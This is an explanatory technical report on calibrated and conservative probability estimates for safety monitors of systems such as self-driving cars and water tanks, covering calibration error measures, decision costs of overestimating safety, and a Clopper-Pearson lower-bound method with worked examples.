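# Conservative probability estimates of safety and how they relate to calibration

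## What calibrated and conservative estimates are

A safety monitor is a program that watches a running system and estimates the probability that it will stay safe for some stated time. The system might be a self-driving car, an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, or a pair of water tanks that should neither run dry nor overflow. In this report, the "desirable event" is always that the system stays safe. When the estimated probability drops, a person or a backup controller can step in before a failure occurs.

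If a monitor underestimates the probability that a car is safe, for example by outputting 0.7 when the true figure is 0.9, it may stop the car unnecessarily. Overestimating that probability may keep the car driving towards an unexpected accident. Engineers therefore use two standards. Calibrated estimates match how often the system turns out to be safe, and conservative estimates match or fall below that frequency.

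Calibration is the older idea and comes from weather forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rained on about one in ten of the days for which she gave a 10% chance of rain.

### The two definitions

Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, put the two standards side by side. Write E for the desirable event. The estimates are calibrated if

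P(E | estimate = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

and they are conservative if

P(E | estimate = p) ≥ p, for every p from 0 to 1.

We can check whether a monitor is calibrated or conservative by collecting every case in which it output, say, 0.8, and counting how many stayed safe. Calibration requires exactly 80%, while conservatism requires at least 80%. The check has to succeed separately for each value the monitor outputs.

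The first definition adapts one from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which was written for programs that classify images and documents. In that paper, the event is that the program's answer is correct, so about 80 of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8 should be right. The arithmetic is the same for a monitor, but the event is that the system stays safe.

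Calibration implies conservatism, because a frequency equal to p is also at least p, but conservatism does not imply calibration. Suppose a monitor outputs 0.8 in every run and the system stays safe in 90% of runs. The estimates are conservative because 0.9 is at least 0.8, but they are not calibrated because the two numbers differ. This definition does not require the margin that "conservative" implies in ordinary speech, so a perfectly calibrated monitor also counts as conservative.

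### Five monitors on the same thousand runs

Suppose a system is run 1,000 times while five monitors observe it. In 600 runs, conditions are good and the system stays safe 90% of the time. In the other 400 runs, conditions are bad and it stays safe half the time. The system is therefore safe in 540 + 200 = 740 runs, an overall frequency of 0.74.

Monitor A outputs 0.9 in good conditions and 0.5 in bad ones. Both figures match the frequencies of safe outcomes, so A is calibrated and therefore conservative.

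Monitor B outputs 0.8 and 0.3. Each figure is below the frequency in its group, which makes B conservative but not calibrated.

Monitor C outputs 0.95 and 0.2. Its average estimate over all the runs is 0.65, well under 0.74, and by that standard C looks cautious. It isn't conservative. An operator who trusts the 0.95 expects 30 failures in the 600 good-condition runs and gets 60. The very low figure for the other 400 runs pulls the average down and does nothing for those 600. (The implication does run the other way: if every output value is at or below its frequency, the average estimate can't exceed the overall frequency.)

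Monitor D always outputs 0. It is conservative because no frequency is below 0, but it is useless because it gives the same warning whether or not the system is safe.

Monitor E always outputs 0.74, and exactly 74% of the 1,000 cases stay safe. So E is both calibrated and conservative, even though it gives the same estimate to a run with a 10% chance of failure and a run with a 50% chance.

### Measuring the error

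Real monitors are rarely perfect by either standard, so researchers measure how far off they are. For each value p that a monitor outputs, let w be the share of cases that get it and q the frequency of safety among them. The gap p − q is positive where the monitor is overconfident, meaning that it puts safety above the true frequency, and negative where it is underconfident. Four measures summarise the gaps:

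- Expected calibration error (ECE): the sum of w × |p − q| over all output values, which is the average size of the gap.
- Maximum calibration error (MCE): the largest |p − q|.
- Conservative calibration error (CCE): the largest p − q, with its sign kept.
- Expected conservative calibration error (ECCE): the same sum as the ECE, restricted to output values where p is greater than q.

The ECE and the MCE are standard measures, and Guo and colleagues credit both to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) introduced the CCE because missed alarms, unlike false alarms, are unsafe. A CCE of zero or below means the monitor is conservative. Cleaveland and colleagues added the ECCE for their water tank monitors.

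A fifth measure, the Brier score, compares each estimate with the outcome of a single run rather than with a frequency. It is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome, with a safe run coded as 1 and an unsafe run as 0, so lower scores are better.

| Monitor | Estimate, good conditions | Estimate, bad conditions | ECE | MCE | CCE | ECCE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
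| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1540 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.1760 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.1915 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | −0.74 | 0 | 0.7400 |
| E | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1924 |

For B the gaps are −0.1 and −0.2. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the CCE is the larger of the two signed gaps, −0.1. For C the gaps are +0.05 and −0.3. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.15. Only the first term, 0.03, counts towards the ECCE. The MCE is at least as large as the ECE, because an average can't exceed the maximum, and at least as large as the CCE, because a signed gap can't exceed its absolute value.

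B and C have nearly the same ECE, although only one of them is conservative. A monitor that outputs 1.0 and 0.7 overestimates safety by as much as B underestimates it, so its ECE, MCE and Brier score are identical to B's. Yet it assigns a safety probability of 1.0 to 600 runs, 60 of which fail. Only the signed measures, CCE (0.20) and ECCE (0.14), distinguish it from B.

When a monitor is conservative, the gaps all have the same sign, so the ECE equals the overall frequency of safety minus the average estimate. This is 0.74 − 0.60 = 0.14 for B and 0.74 − 0 = 0.74 for D. The ECE therefore measures how much the monitor's caution makes it underestimate safety on average.

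The Brier score catches something that none of the four gap measures can, namely the difference between A and E. *Calibeating*, a paper on forecasting, makes the point with two weather forecasters. *Calibeating* (2022) gives both of them a calibration error of practically zero, but one has a Brier score of 0, because her forecasts match the weather every day, and the other has 1/4, the score of someone who gives a 50% chance of rain every morning. The algebra behind this is short, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets it out. For one output value p with frequency q, the expected squared error is

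q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is miscalibration. The term q(1 − q) is the variation due to chance, which remains even when the monitor's estimate is exactly right. A 1973 result by Murphy splits the second term further, so that the whole score becomes reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the average of (p − q)². Uncertainty depends only on the overall frequency, 0.74, and is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924 for all five monitors. Resolution measures how far the frequencies for different output values spread around 0.74. It is 0.0384 for A, B and C, and zero for D and E, since a constant estimate has no resolution.

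According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a useful forecast should have more resolution than reliability error, meaning its Brier score is below the uncertainty term. B and C both have a resolution of 0.0384. B meets the condition comfortably, with a reliability term of 0.022. C barely meets it, with a reliability term of 0.0375, because the wrong probabilities it gives the two groups cancel nearly all the benefit of separating them.

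The last measure, the AUC, depends only on the order of the estimates. It is the chance that a randomly chosen safe case gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsafe one, with ties counting half. A, B and C all rank good conditions above bad ones, so all three have an AUC of about 0.75. D and E have an AUC of 0.5, the same as random guessing. Because the AUC doesn't depend on the size of the estimates, a monitor can have an excellent AUC and still be badly overconfident.

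Some authors use "overconfident" differently. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) also splits the calibration error into an overconfident and an underconfident part, but it measures confidence in whichever outcome the program rates as more likely. For example, B estimates a 0.3 chance of safety in bad conditions, where the true frequency is 0.5. B therefore puts the chance of failure at 0.7, which is too high, so it is overconfident by the definition in *V-ECE*. By the ECCE's definition it is underconfident, because its estimate of safety is too low. The ECCE's definition is the one that matters for a safety monitor, and the rest of this report uses it.

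The table uses true frequencies, which in practice researchers have to estimate from a finite set of runs. Most monitors output a continuous range of values, so researchers first sort the monitor's estimates into bins. Ruchkin and colleagues use ten bins of width 0.1 and compare the average estimate in each bin with the observed frequency. Plotting frequency against estimate gives a reliability diagram, on which the points for a calibrated monitor lie on the diagonal and those for a conservative monitor lie on or above it.

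Binning can hide overconfidence. Suppose that half the cases in a bin have an estimate of 0.81 and a true frequency of 0.91, and the other half have an estimate of 0.89 and a true frequency of 0.79. The average estimate and the average true frequency are both 0.85, so the measured gap is zero, but the true CCE is 0.10.

Chance can also make a calibrated monitor look overconfident. In good conditions, monitor A correctly outputs 0.9, but in about 32% of batches of 20 such runs, fewer than 18 will be safe and A will look overconfident. Berta and colleagues note that the binned ECE is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. On test problems where they knew the true error, most methods that fitted and scored on the same data overestimated it in 69 to 98% of trials. This noise should affect the CCE more than the ECE, because taking a maximum selects the bin where chance has made the monitor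 look most overconfident. A small positive CCE on a few hundred runs is therefore weak evidence that a monitor is overconfident.

### What "never overstates" means

A monitor is conservative if it doesn't overstate safety over the long run. For example, of the runs in which it estimates the probability of safety as 0.8, at most one in five may end in failure. A single failure after an estimate of 0.8 doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, because it allowed for failure one time in five.

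The slogan can be false for a group of runs. Monitor E satisfies the definition, yet it outputs 0.74 in the 400 runs with bad conditions, where the true figure is 0.5. An operator relying on it would expect 104 failures in those runs, but 200 happen. The definition pools all runs that share an estimate, so the monitor's understatement in the 600 runs with good conditions exactly cancels this error.

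Statisticians have long known that calibration is a weak requirement. Grünwald (2016), in *Safe Probability*, calls it minimal and observes that someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day of the year will be roughly calibrated in the Netherlands, where it rains on about half of all days. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that some forecasting methods are sure to be calibrated in the long run whatever the weather does. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) notes that a model can be far from the true classifier and still be calibrated.

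A stronger requirement, which rules E out, is that in every situation the estimate be at most the true probability that the system stays safe. We write this probability as q(s), where s is a description of the situation, such as the current speed, the water level or the state of the road.

This situation-level demand implies the frequency definition if, given the situation, the estimate carries no further information about what will happen, as when the monitor computes its estimate from s alone. The frequency of safety among all situations in which the monitor outputs p is then an average of the values q(s). The situation-level demand requires each of these values to be at least p, so their average is too, which makes the estimate conservative by the frequency definition. Monitor E shows that the converse is false.

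Which monitors pass depends on how finely one describes the situation. With only "good" and "bad" conditions, A, B and D pass and C and E fail. But if the 600 good-condition runs consist of 300 that are always safe and 300 that are safe 80% of the time, A fails because its 0.9 is too high for the second kind. B's margin still lets it pass, with an estimate of 0.8. If the description is detailed enough to determine the outcome, every q(s) is 0 or 1, and a monitor must output 0 before every failure to pass. Only D or a monitor with perfect foresight can do that. The stronger demand is therefore reasonable only relative to a stated level of detail, which is usually the present state of the system, without the outcomes of future chance events.

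Grünwald calls having the correct probability in each situation "validity" and puts it at the top of his hierarchy of standards, but he doubts that even good weather forecasters reach it or need to. On his account, they predict well without having the right probability for every combination of air pressures and temperatures. His analysis also shows that a probability that ignores some feature of the situation is safe to use only if the losses don't depend on that feature. For example, if every failure causes a loss of 1 unit, Monitor E's probabilities imply an expected loss of 0.26 per run, which is exactly right. If a failure causes a loss of 1 unit in good conditions and 10 in bad, they imply about 1.2 per run, while the true figure is about 2.1.

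A change in the mix of runs has a similar effect. If bad conditions make up 60% of runs instead of 40%, the overall frequency of safety falls to 0.66, and E, still at 0.74, is no longer calibrated or conservative. A and B stay conservative because each of their estimates is at or below the true probability in its own group, however often that group comes up. Engineers therefore have good reason to aim for the stronger requirement when a monitor will run in places unlike the ones where they tested it.

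### When calibration is only approximate

Calibration implies conservatism, but near-calibration, as measured by the ECE, does not imply near-conservatism. This matters because perfect calibration is impossible in practical settings, according to Guo and colleagues. A group that makes up a share w of the runs and has an overestimate of g adds only w × g to the ECE. For example, a monitor might be exactly right in 99% of runs and output 0.95 in the remaining 1%, half of which fail. Its ECE would be 0.0045, which most engineers would call excellent, but its CCE would be 0.45. This problem is especially relevant to safety monitors because dangerous cases tend to be rare.

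Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, give a less extreme example. A predictor outputs 0.2 for 90% of cases, where the true frequency is 0.3, and 0.8 for the other 10%, where it is 0.6. The ECE is 0.11, and the worst gap is a 0.2 overestimate.

A bound on the MCE fixes this. If the MCE is at most ε, replacing every estimate p with p − ε, or with 0 where that would be negative, makes the estimates conservative. Any new estimate r above 0 comes from the old estimate r + ε. The frequency of safety among those cases is within ε of r + ε, so it is at least r. A new estimate of 0 can't be too high. This proof uses only the bound on overestimation, so a bound on the CCE is enough. Subtracting Monitor C's CCE of 0.05 makes it conservative, with outputs of 0.90 and 0.15. Subtracting its MCE of 0.30 would also work, but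 would lower the outputs to 0.65 and 0.

Subtracting a bound on the ECE from every estimate may not make the estimates conservative. In Gupta and Ramdas's example, the ECE is 0.11, and subtracting that still leaves an estimate of 0.69 where the frequency is 0.6. Subtracting 0.2 gives conservative estimates of 0.6 and 0, but nine cases in ten now get an estimate of 0 although 30% of them turn out well, and the ECE rises to 0.27.

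The bound has to come from somewhere, and Gupta and Ramdas prove one for a method called histogram binning. Take n held-out cases, meaning cases that played no part in building the original predictor. Sort them by that predictor's score and cut them into B bins of equal size. For a new case, find its bin and output the share of held-out cases in that bin for which the event happened. With probability at least 1 − α over the choice of held-out cases, every output is then within

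ε = √( ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

of the true frequency, where ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. The proof applies a standard inequality on how far an average of independent outcomes can stray from its expected value, once per bin, and adds up the B chances of failure. With α = 0.1, the bound is at most 0.08 for 5,000 cases in 10 bins and at most 0.06 for 20,000 cases in 22 bins.

These deductions are large for safety work. A monitor that subtracts 0.08 can never output more than 0.92, however safe the system is. Under the formula, reducing ε to 0.001 with 10 bins requires about 26 million held-out cases. Sharper inequalities for frequencies close to 1 would require far fewer, but a flat deduction would still lower the estimate for a run that is very unlikely to fail by as much as the estimate for a doubtful one.

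The guarantee also has two limits that more data can't remove. It covers only new cases drawn from the same distribution as the held-out ones. It also works at the level of output values, so it can't help with monitor E, whose MCE is already zero. Subtracting that MCE leaves the estimates for the 400 riskier runs unchanged.

### Estimates of danger

Many systems report the probability of a collision or a failure instead of the probability of safety. Underestimating safety means overestimating danger, so conservative estimates of danger err on the high side. If a monitor's safety estimates are conservative, then at most a fraction r of the cases where it estimates the probability of danger as r will fail, because it estimates the probability of safety in those cases as 1 − r and at least that fraction of them are safe. For example, Monitor B's safety estimates of 0.8 and 0.3 correspond to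 danger estimates of 0.2 and 0.7, which are higher than the true failure rates of 0.1 and 0.5. A collision predictor designed to underestimate danger, rather than safety, would not be conservative.

Conservatism depends on which outcome one calls desirable, whereas estimates of safety are calibrated exactly when the matching estimates of failure are. If a monitor is conservative about safety and, by the same definition, about failure, then safety must occur both at least and at most as often as the monitor estimates, so the monitor is calibrated.

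## Choosing a speed when the road may be blocked

An engineer who makes a monitor conservative deliberately gives up some accuracy, usually because overestimating safety can do far more harm than underestimating it. Allikivi, Järve and Kull (2024), in *Cautious Calibration in Binary Classification*, analyze this for a self-driving car. A program estimates from camera images the probability that the road ahead is clear, and the car uses that estimate to choose its speed. Driving fast saves time on a clear road but makes a collision worse.

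### What an overestimate costs

Allikivi and colleagues treat the choice of speed as a choice of risk level r, which can be any number from 0 upwards. The car gains r if the road is clear and loses r^l if it is blocked, where l is a constant greater than 1. If the true probability of a clear road is c, the expected outcome is

c × r − (1 − c) × r^l.

To find the best r, we take the derivative, c − l(1 − c) × r^(l − 1), and set it to zero. This gives

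r = (c / (l(1 − c)))^(1/(l − 1)).

With l = 2, the formula becomes r = c / (2(1 − c)), which is half the odds of a clear road. If c is 0.98, the odds are 49 to 1, the best risk level is 24.5 and the expected outcome is about 12.0. But the car has only an estimate of c to put into the formula. The table gives the results for five estimates when the true probability is 0.98.

| Estimate | Risk level chosen | Expected outcome if the estimate were right | True expected outcome |
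|---|---|---|---|
| 0.965 | 13.8 | 6.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.97 | 16.2 | 7.8 | 10.6 |
| 0.98 | 24.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 24.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.995 | 99.5 | 49.5 | −100.5 |

An estimate that is 0.01 too low reduces the car's payoff by 1.4, while one that is 0.01 too high reduces it by 12.5, more than the car stood to gain. The losses differ because the speed depends on the odds that the road is clear. Raising the estimate from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the estimated chance of an obstacle and so doubles the speed, while lowering it to 0.97 cuts the speed by only a third.

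The same holds for any l. Suppose the estimated odds are k times the true odds. Substituting the chosen risk level into the expected outcome gives c × r × (1 − k/l). The outcome stays positive however much the car underestimates safety, because k is then below 1, but it turns negative if the car overestimates safety enough that k exceeds l. With l = 2 and a true probability of 0.98, the outcome is negative once the estimate exceeds about 0.9899. With a true probability of 0.999, the threshold is about 0.9995, so a smaller overestimate is enough to turn a gain into a loss when the road is safer.

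Overestimates matter less when l is larger, because the formula already gives a lower speed. With l = 3, an estimate of 0.99 still yields an expected outcome of 1.8, compared with a best possible 2.6.

Many monitors control only whether the car stops. Suppose that stopping has a loss of 1 and an accident has a loss of 100. If c is the probability of safety, continuing has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − c). This equals the loss from stopping when c is 0.99, so the car should continue only above that threshold. If the car stops when the true probability of safety is 0.995, its loss is 1, which is 0.5 more than the expected loss from continuing. If it continues when the true probability is 0.95, its expected loss is 5, which is 4 more than the loss from stopping.

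This example supports conservatism less strongly than the choice of speed does. A wrong decision wastes 100 times the distance between the true probability and the threshold of 0.99, whichever side the true probability is on. The two figures differ because 0.95 is eight times as far from the threshold as 0.995. The true probability can be at most 0.01 above the threshold, so an unnecessary stop never wastes more than 1, but it can be as much as 0.99 below, so wrongly continuing can waste up to 99. A conservative monitor is therefore valuable for this decision mainly if large overestimates are possible, whereas small overestimates are enough to do damage when choosing a speed.

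### The case for putting caution in the threshold

A threshold of 0.99 is already cautious, since it makes the car stop even when the chance of an accident is only one in fifty. An engineer who also lowers the safety estimates accounts for the harm of an accident twice. On this view, the monitor should output calibrated probabilities, and whoever uses them should account for the consequences when choosing a threshold.

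*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* describes a 2026 design of this kind for tasks such as blocking malicious messages. The scoring program stays fixed and the threshold provides the caution, so the system blocks messages with inconclusive scores as well as those with high scores.

Keeping the probability estimate separate from the harm an accident would do also makes mistakes easier to diagnose. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) has a language model state the probability of an event and then choose between acting and holding back. The experimenters can then tell whether a bad decision came from a wrong probability or from weighing the outcomes incorrectly. If a monitor lowers its estimates of safety to allow for the harm an accident would do, an operator who sees a needless stop can't tell whether the monitor misjudged the road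 or gave accidents too much weight.

Calibration also has a mathematical advantage, which *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) summarises as "no surprises" and "no regrets". Suppose someone takes the action that would minimise expected loss if the estimates were exactly right. If the estimates are calibrated, the average loss will equal the loss that person expected, and no other way of turning the estimates into actions would have given a lower average loss. Both guarantees hold for every loss function, so the monitor's designer doesn't need to know what the estimates will be used for.

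Conversely, Gopalan and colleagues note, citing Foster and Vohra, that for every miscalibrated predictor there is some loss function for which changing the estimates would help. A monitor that is conservative but not calibrated is therefore always worse than it could be for some user. Suppose a monitor outputs 0.8 where the true frequency of safety is 0.9. A user who assigns a loss of 1 to stopping and 8 to an accident has a threshold of 0.875, so she stops and incurs a loss of 1, although continuing would have given her a loss of 0.8 on average.

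Conservative estimates give up the "no regrets" guarantee but preserve half of "no surprises". If an action turns out at least as well when the system stays safe, the user's average loss from it is at most what she planned for. This is because the true frequency of safety is at least the estimate, and the action's expected loss does not increase as the probability of safety rises. In the table, the car that relies on 0.97 expects 7.8 and gets 10.6, while the car that relies on 0.99 expects 24.5 and loses 0.5.

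### Finite data and the direction of the error

This objection assumes perfectly calibrated estimates, which nobody has. Engineers fit a calibration curve, which converts a program's raw scores into probabilities, on a finite set of held-out cases. Allikivi and colleagues used isotonic regression to fit 100 such curves to data simulated from one true curve. This standard method fits a rising step function to the outcomes. On average the fitted curves were close to the truth, but each one was too high at some scores and too low at others. An engineer has only one curve and doesn't know where it is too high.

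Suppose the fitted estimate for the earlier car, with l = 2 and a true probability of 0.98, is equally likely to be 0.97 or 0.99. The estimate is right on average, but the car's average outcome is only 5.1, compared with 12.0 if it used the correct estimate. Subtracting 0.01 from the estimate raises the average outcome to 10.4. Subtracting 0.02 raises it only to 9.1, so some caution helps in this example, but too much reduces the benefit.

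These estimates aren't calibrated, because the road is clear only 98% of the time when the car is given 0.99. If they were calibrated, subtracting a margin would gain nothing. The expected outcome is a linear function of c, so if the car gets the estimate 0.99 on a mixture of roads whose average probability is 0.99, the best single speed is the one for 0.99. A margin can therefore help only if errors don't cancel among the cases that get the same estimate. Perfect calibration guarantees that they cancel, but a single curve fitted to limited data doesn't, because an error at one score recurs every time that score comes up.

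The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a predictor is from being calibrated, but Gopalan and colleagues point out that, in general, an engineer can't audit it from finitely many samples. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) makes an exception for predictors whose output is constant over ranges of scores, such as histogram binning. The exception doesn't cover logistic regression, one of the most common ways to produce probabilities.

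Data can still certify some things. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) introduces a different measure of calibration error that can be estimated from samples. This measure limits how much users lose by relying on the probability estimates, provided they respond to them in a prescribed way. However, guarantees of this kind concern average losses.

The same is true of the ECE, which is a loose upper limit on the loss from trusting miscalibrated estimates, according to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025). The earlier monitor's only error is to output 0.95 in 1% of runs, half of which fail. If stopping has a loss of 1 and an accident has a loss of 10, the threshold is 0.9 and the car continues in all of those runs. Their average loss is 5, compared with 1 for stopping, but averaged over all runs the extra loss is only 0.04. Whether that is acceptable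 depends on whether the operator cares about the total loss or the loss on each kind of road. Allikivi and colleagues want to avoid very bad outcomes for every score, which is a stronger aim than a good average.

Engineers can also build caution into the tests of a monitor, without lowering its estimates. In *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2026) designs statistical tests that reject a forecaster for overconfidence but not for underconfidence, and that tolerate errors too small to matter. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes a score that penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, giving the example of a program that decides whether it is safe for a plane to land. These checks also need plenty of data, because small samples are noisy.

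### One user or several

A user could deal with imperfect estimates by raising the threshold. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) studies which threshold limits the worst-case loss when the maximum calibration error (MCE) has a known bound. In the stop-or-continue example, if the MCE is at most 0.015, an estimate just above 0.99 could correspond to a true frequency of 0.975, so continuing could waste 1.5. Stopping can't waste more than 1. Raising the threshold to 0.995 reduces the possible waste from continuing to 1, and no threshold has a better worst case. If the MCE is at most 0.005, the threshold should stay at 0.99, because continuing and stopping already have the same worst-case waste there.

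For one user with one threshold, making the car more cautious by raising that threshold by 0.005 has exactly the same effect on its behaviour as subtracting 0.005 from every estimate.

It does make a difference when the estimates have several users. Suppose the manager of the car's depot uses the same estimates to decide whether to keep a spare car ready. The spare costs 1, and a failure without one costs 2, so the manager's threshold is 0.5. With an MCE of at most 0.015, the manager should keep that threshold, because errors in both directions are equally costly. A margin that suits the car would make the manager pay for spares too often.

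A more serious conflict arises when the fallback is dangerous too. Suppose a sudden stop in a tunnel has a 3% chance of causing an accident as severe as the one the car might have if it continued. The car should then stop only if the probability that it can continue safely is below 0.97. If that probability is really 0.99 but a conservative monitor outputs 0.96, the car stops and triples its risk of an accident from 1% to 3%.

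Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) describe a way to tailor caution to each user in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*. The user considers every set of true frequencies compatible with what is known about the forecaster's calibration, and picks the decision rule that does best in the worst case. In practice, the user replaces the forecast with a more pessimistic one and acts as if it were correct. What counts as pessimistic depends on what the user stands to lose, so the depot manager and the car would adjust the same forecast differently.

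They also prove that this adjustment disappears under decision calibration, which is weaker than full calibration because it requires forecasts to be calibrated only in the ways that matter for given decisions. One forecaster can meet this requirement for many users at once, and each user can then take the forecasts at face value. In tests on two datasets, their cautious rule did better than the trusting one when conditions changed but the forecaster's calibration guarantee still held, and only slightly worse when conditions stayed the same.

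The claim that calibration serves everyone also assumes that users care only about expected outcomes. Kiyani and colleagues note that almost all of the work on calibration and decisions makes this assumption. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) finds that people who want an outcome they can count on with high probability are better served by a set of possible outcomes, but leaves open whether one output can serve many such people if they value outcomes differently. Calibration also isn't strictly necessary to serve many users who care only about expected outcomes. *U-Calibration* (2023) shows that some miscalibrated forecasts also keep every such user's regret low.

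People may also undo a margin they haven't been told about. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants adjusted to how an AI stated its confidence. When it was overconfident, they revised their trust more after its mistakes than after its correct answers (fitted learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29). Operators who find a monitor always reads low may learn to add the difference back, and would then be overconfident if its estimates were later corrected.

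A monitor that controls one automatic brake can therefore output only a conservative estimate, because its designer knows how bad each kind of error would be and what the fallback is. If several people or programs will use the output, a calibrated estimate with a lower bound is better.

### Building a lower bound from held-out cases

Allikivi and colleagues propose a method that produces such a bound. It uses a program that gives each image a score, and held-out images for which the engineer knows whether the road was clear. The method assumes that a higher score never means a lower true probability, but it doesn't rely on the size of the scores.

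1. Sort the held-out cases from the lowest score to the highest.
2. For each case, take a window of m cases that ends with that case, so that it and the m − 1 cases just below it are included.
3. Count the successes in the window, meaning the images in which the road was clear.
4. From that count, compute a one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower bound and use it as the estimate for the last case in the window.

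The Clopper-Pearson bound dates from 1934. It assumes that every case has the same probability p of success. If p is low, getting at least as many successes as we observed is very unlikely. At 99% confidence, the bound is the largest p for which the chance of getting that many is at most 1%. With 999 successes in 1,000 cases, for example, the bound is about 0.993.

The formula assumes equal probabilities, but the cases in the window have different ones. Because the cases are sorted, none has a higher probability than the last. Raising all the probabilities to that level could only make a high count more likely. So if the last case's probability were below the bound, the chance of seeing so many successes would be at most 1%. The estimate for any one chosen case is therefore too high with probability at most 1% over the draw of held-out data.

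The shortcut of dividing cases into bins and giving every case in a bin the same lower bound fails for the lower-scoring cases. Suppose a bin holds 2,000 cases whose true probability of success rises evenly from 0.90 to 0.99. About 1,890 will be successes, which gives a lower bound of about 0.93. This is below the bin's average of 0.945, but it is too high for roughly the lowest third of the bin.

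That bin is still conservative by the frequency definition, because 94.5% of the cases given the estimate 0.93 are successes. Allikivi and colleagues use a stricter standard, which requires the estimate for each score to be no higher than the true probability of success at that score. This protects an operator whose cases from the bin mostly have low scores, but a single score can still cover both easy and difficult roads.

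Their solution underestimates the high-scoring cases. The best case in the example has a true probability of 0.99 but gets only 0.93, because its window contains weaker cases. A shorter window would contain fewer of them but provide less evidence. A second version of the method tries every window length between two limits and takes the highest bound. Picking the highest of many bounds would normally make the result overconfident, so the method uses simulations to correct for this.

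### How much data a high estimate needs

If all m cases in a window are successes, the Clopper-Pearson bound at 99% confidence is the value of p for which p^m = 0.01. For a window of 2,000 cases, this is about 0.9977, and the estimate can't go higher even if the road is always clear.

For the car with l = 2, a ceiling of 0.9977 limits the risk level to about 217. If the road is really clear 99.9% of the time, the car gets 68% of the best possible expected outcome. If it is clear 99.99% of the time, the car gets only about 8%, because the best speed would be more than 20 times the car's speed.

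Reversing the calculation gives the number of successes needed for a given estimate. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives the formula n ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α), where n is the number of successes in a row, α is the failure rate to be ruled out, and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With δ = 0.01, an estimate of 0.999 needs about 4,600 successes in a row, and an estimate of 0.9999 needs about 46,000.

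A monitor's usefulness can depend on these numbers. If an accident is 1,000 times as bad as stopping, the threshold is 0.999, so a monitor with a window of 2,000 cases would stop the car every time.

One failure in the window raises the number of cases needed for an estimate of 0.999 from 4,600 to about 6,600. An engineer also can't count on seeing 4,600 successes in a row. Even if the true probability is 0.9995, which is higher than the estimate she wants to justify, the chance of no failures in 4,600 cases is only about 10%.

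Because the margin depends on the amount of data, conservative estimates can also put two options in the wrong order. Suppose a car can choose between a road with 1,900 safe trips out of 2,000 and another with 98 out of 100. The observed frequencies are 0.95 and 0.98, but the lower bounds are about 0.94 and 0.92. If the observed frequencies are right, a car that compares the bounds will take the more dangerous road.

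The 99% confidence is separate from the estimate itself. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) considers the same bounds for the rate of harmful outputs and lists as a limitation that they are correct only up to the chosen confidence. A bound of 0.9977 does not limit how low the true probability may be in the 1% of cases where the bound fails.

### The 2024 experiment

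With real images, nobody knows the true probability for each score, so Allikivi and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data. They generated 100 true calibration curves, each with 10,000 increasing probabilities between 0.9 and 1. For each curve they drew 500 sets of random outcomes, and they fitted every method to all 50,000 resulting calibration sets. They set the confidence to 99% and the window to 2,000 cases, then picked a random position on each fitted curve and checked whether the estimate exceeded the true probability. They excluded the lowest 2,000 positions because their method gives estimates for almost none of them.

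They also ran more cautious versions of the methods, in which they capped the estimates at the highest value their own method could output and lowered some of them so that no case got a higher estimate than one with a better score.

| Method | Estimates that were too high | With the cautious adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' method, fixed window | 0.19% | 0.007% |
| Authors' method, best of many windows | 0.63% | 0.007% |
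| Isotonic bins with Clopper-Pearson bounds | 2.0% | 0.68% |
| Merged isotonic bins with Clopper-Pearson bounds | 8.9% | 8.5% |
| Simplified Venn-Abers | 40% | 39% |
| Logistic calibration | 50% | 49% |
| Beta calibration | 51% | 46% |
| Isotonic calibration | 55% | 49% |

The last three are standard calibration methods, and they overestimated the probability about half the time. This isn't a defect by their own standard, since they aim for the true value, but it confirms that their remaining error is about as likely to be too high as too low. Simplified Venn-Abers refits the isotonic curve after adding one imaginary failure. One extra failure barely changes a curve fitted to 10,000 cases, which explains why this method overestimated the probability 40% of the time. Both versions of the paper's method overestimated it less often than the 1% that the theory allows.

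That 1% applies to one randomly chosen position, because the windows of neighbouring cases overlap and an unlucky stretch of data can make many estimates wrong at once. With the cautious adjustments, more than 99% of the fitted curves had no estimate that was too high. In the worst curves, up to 17% of the estimates were too high.

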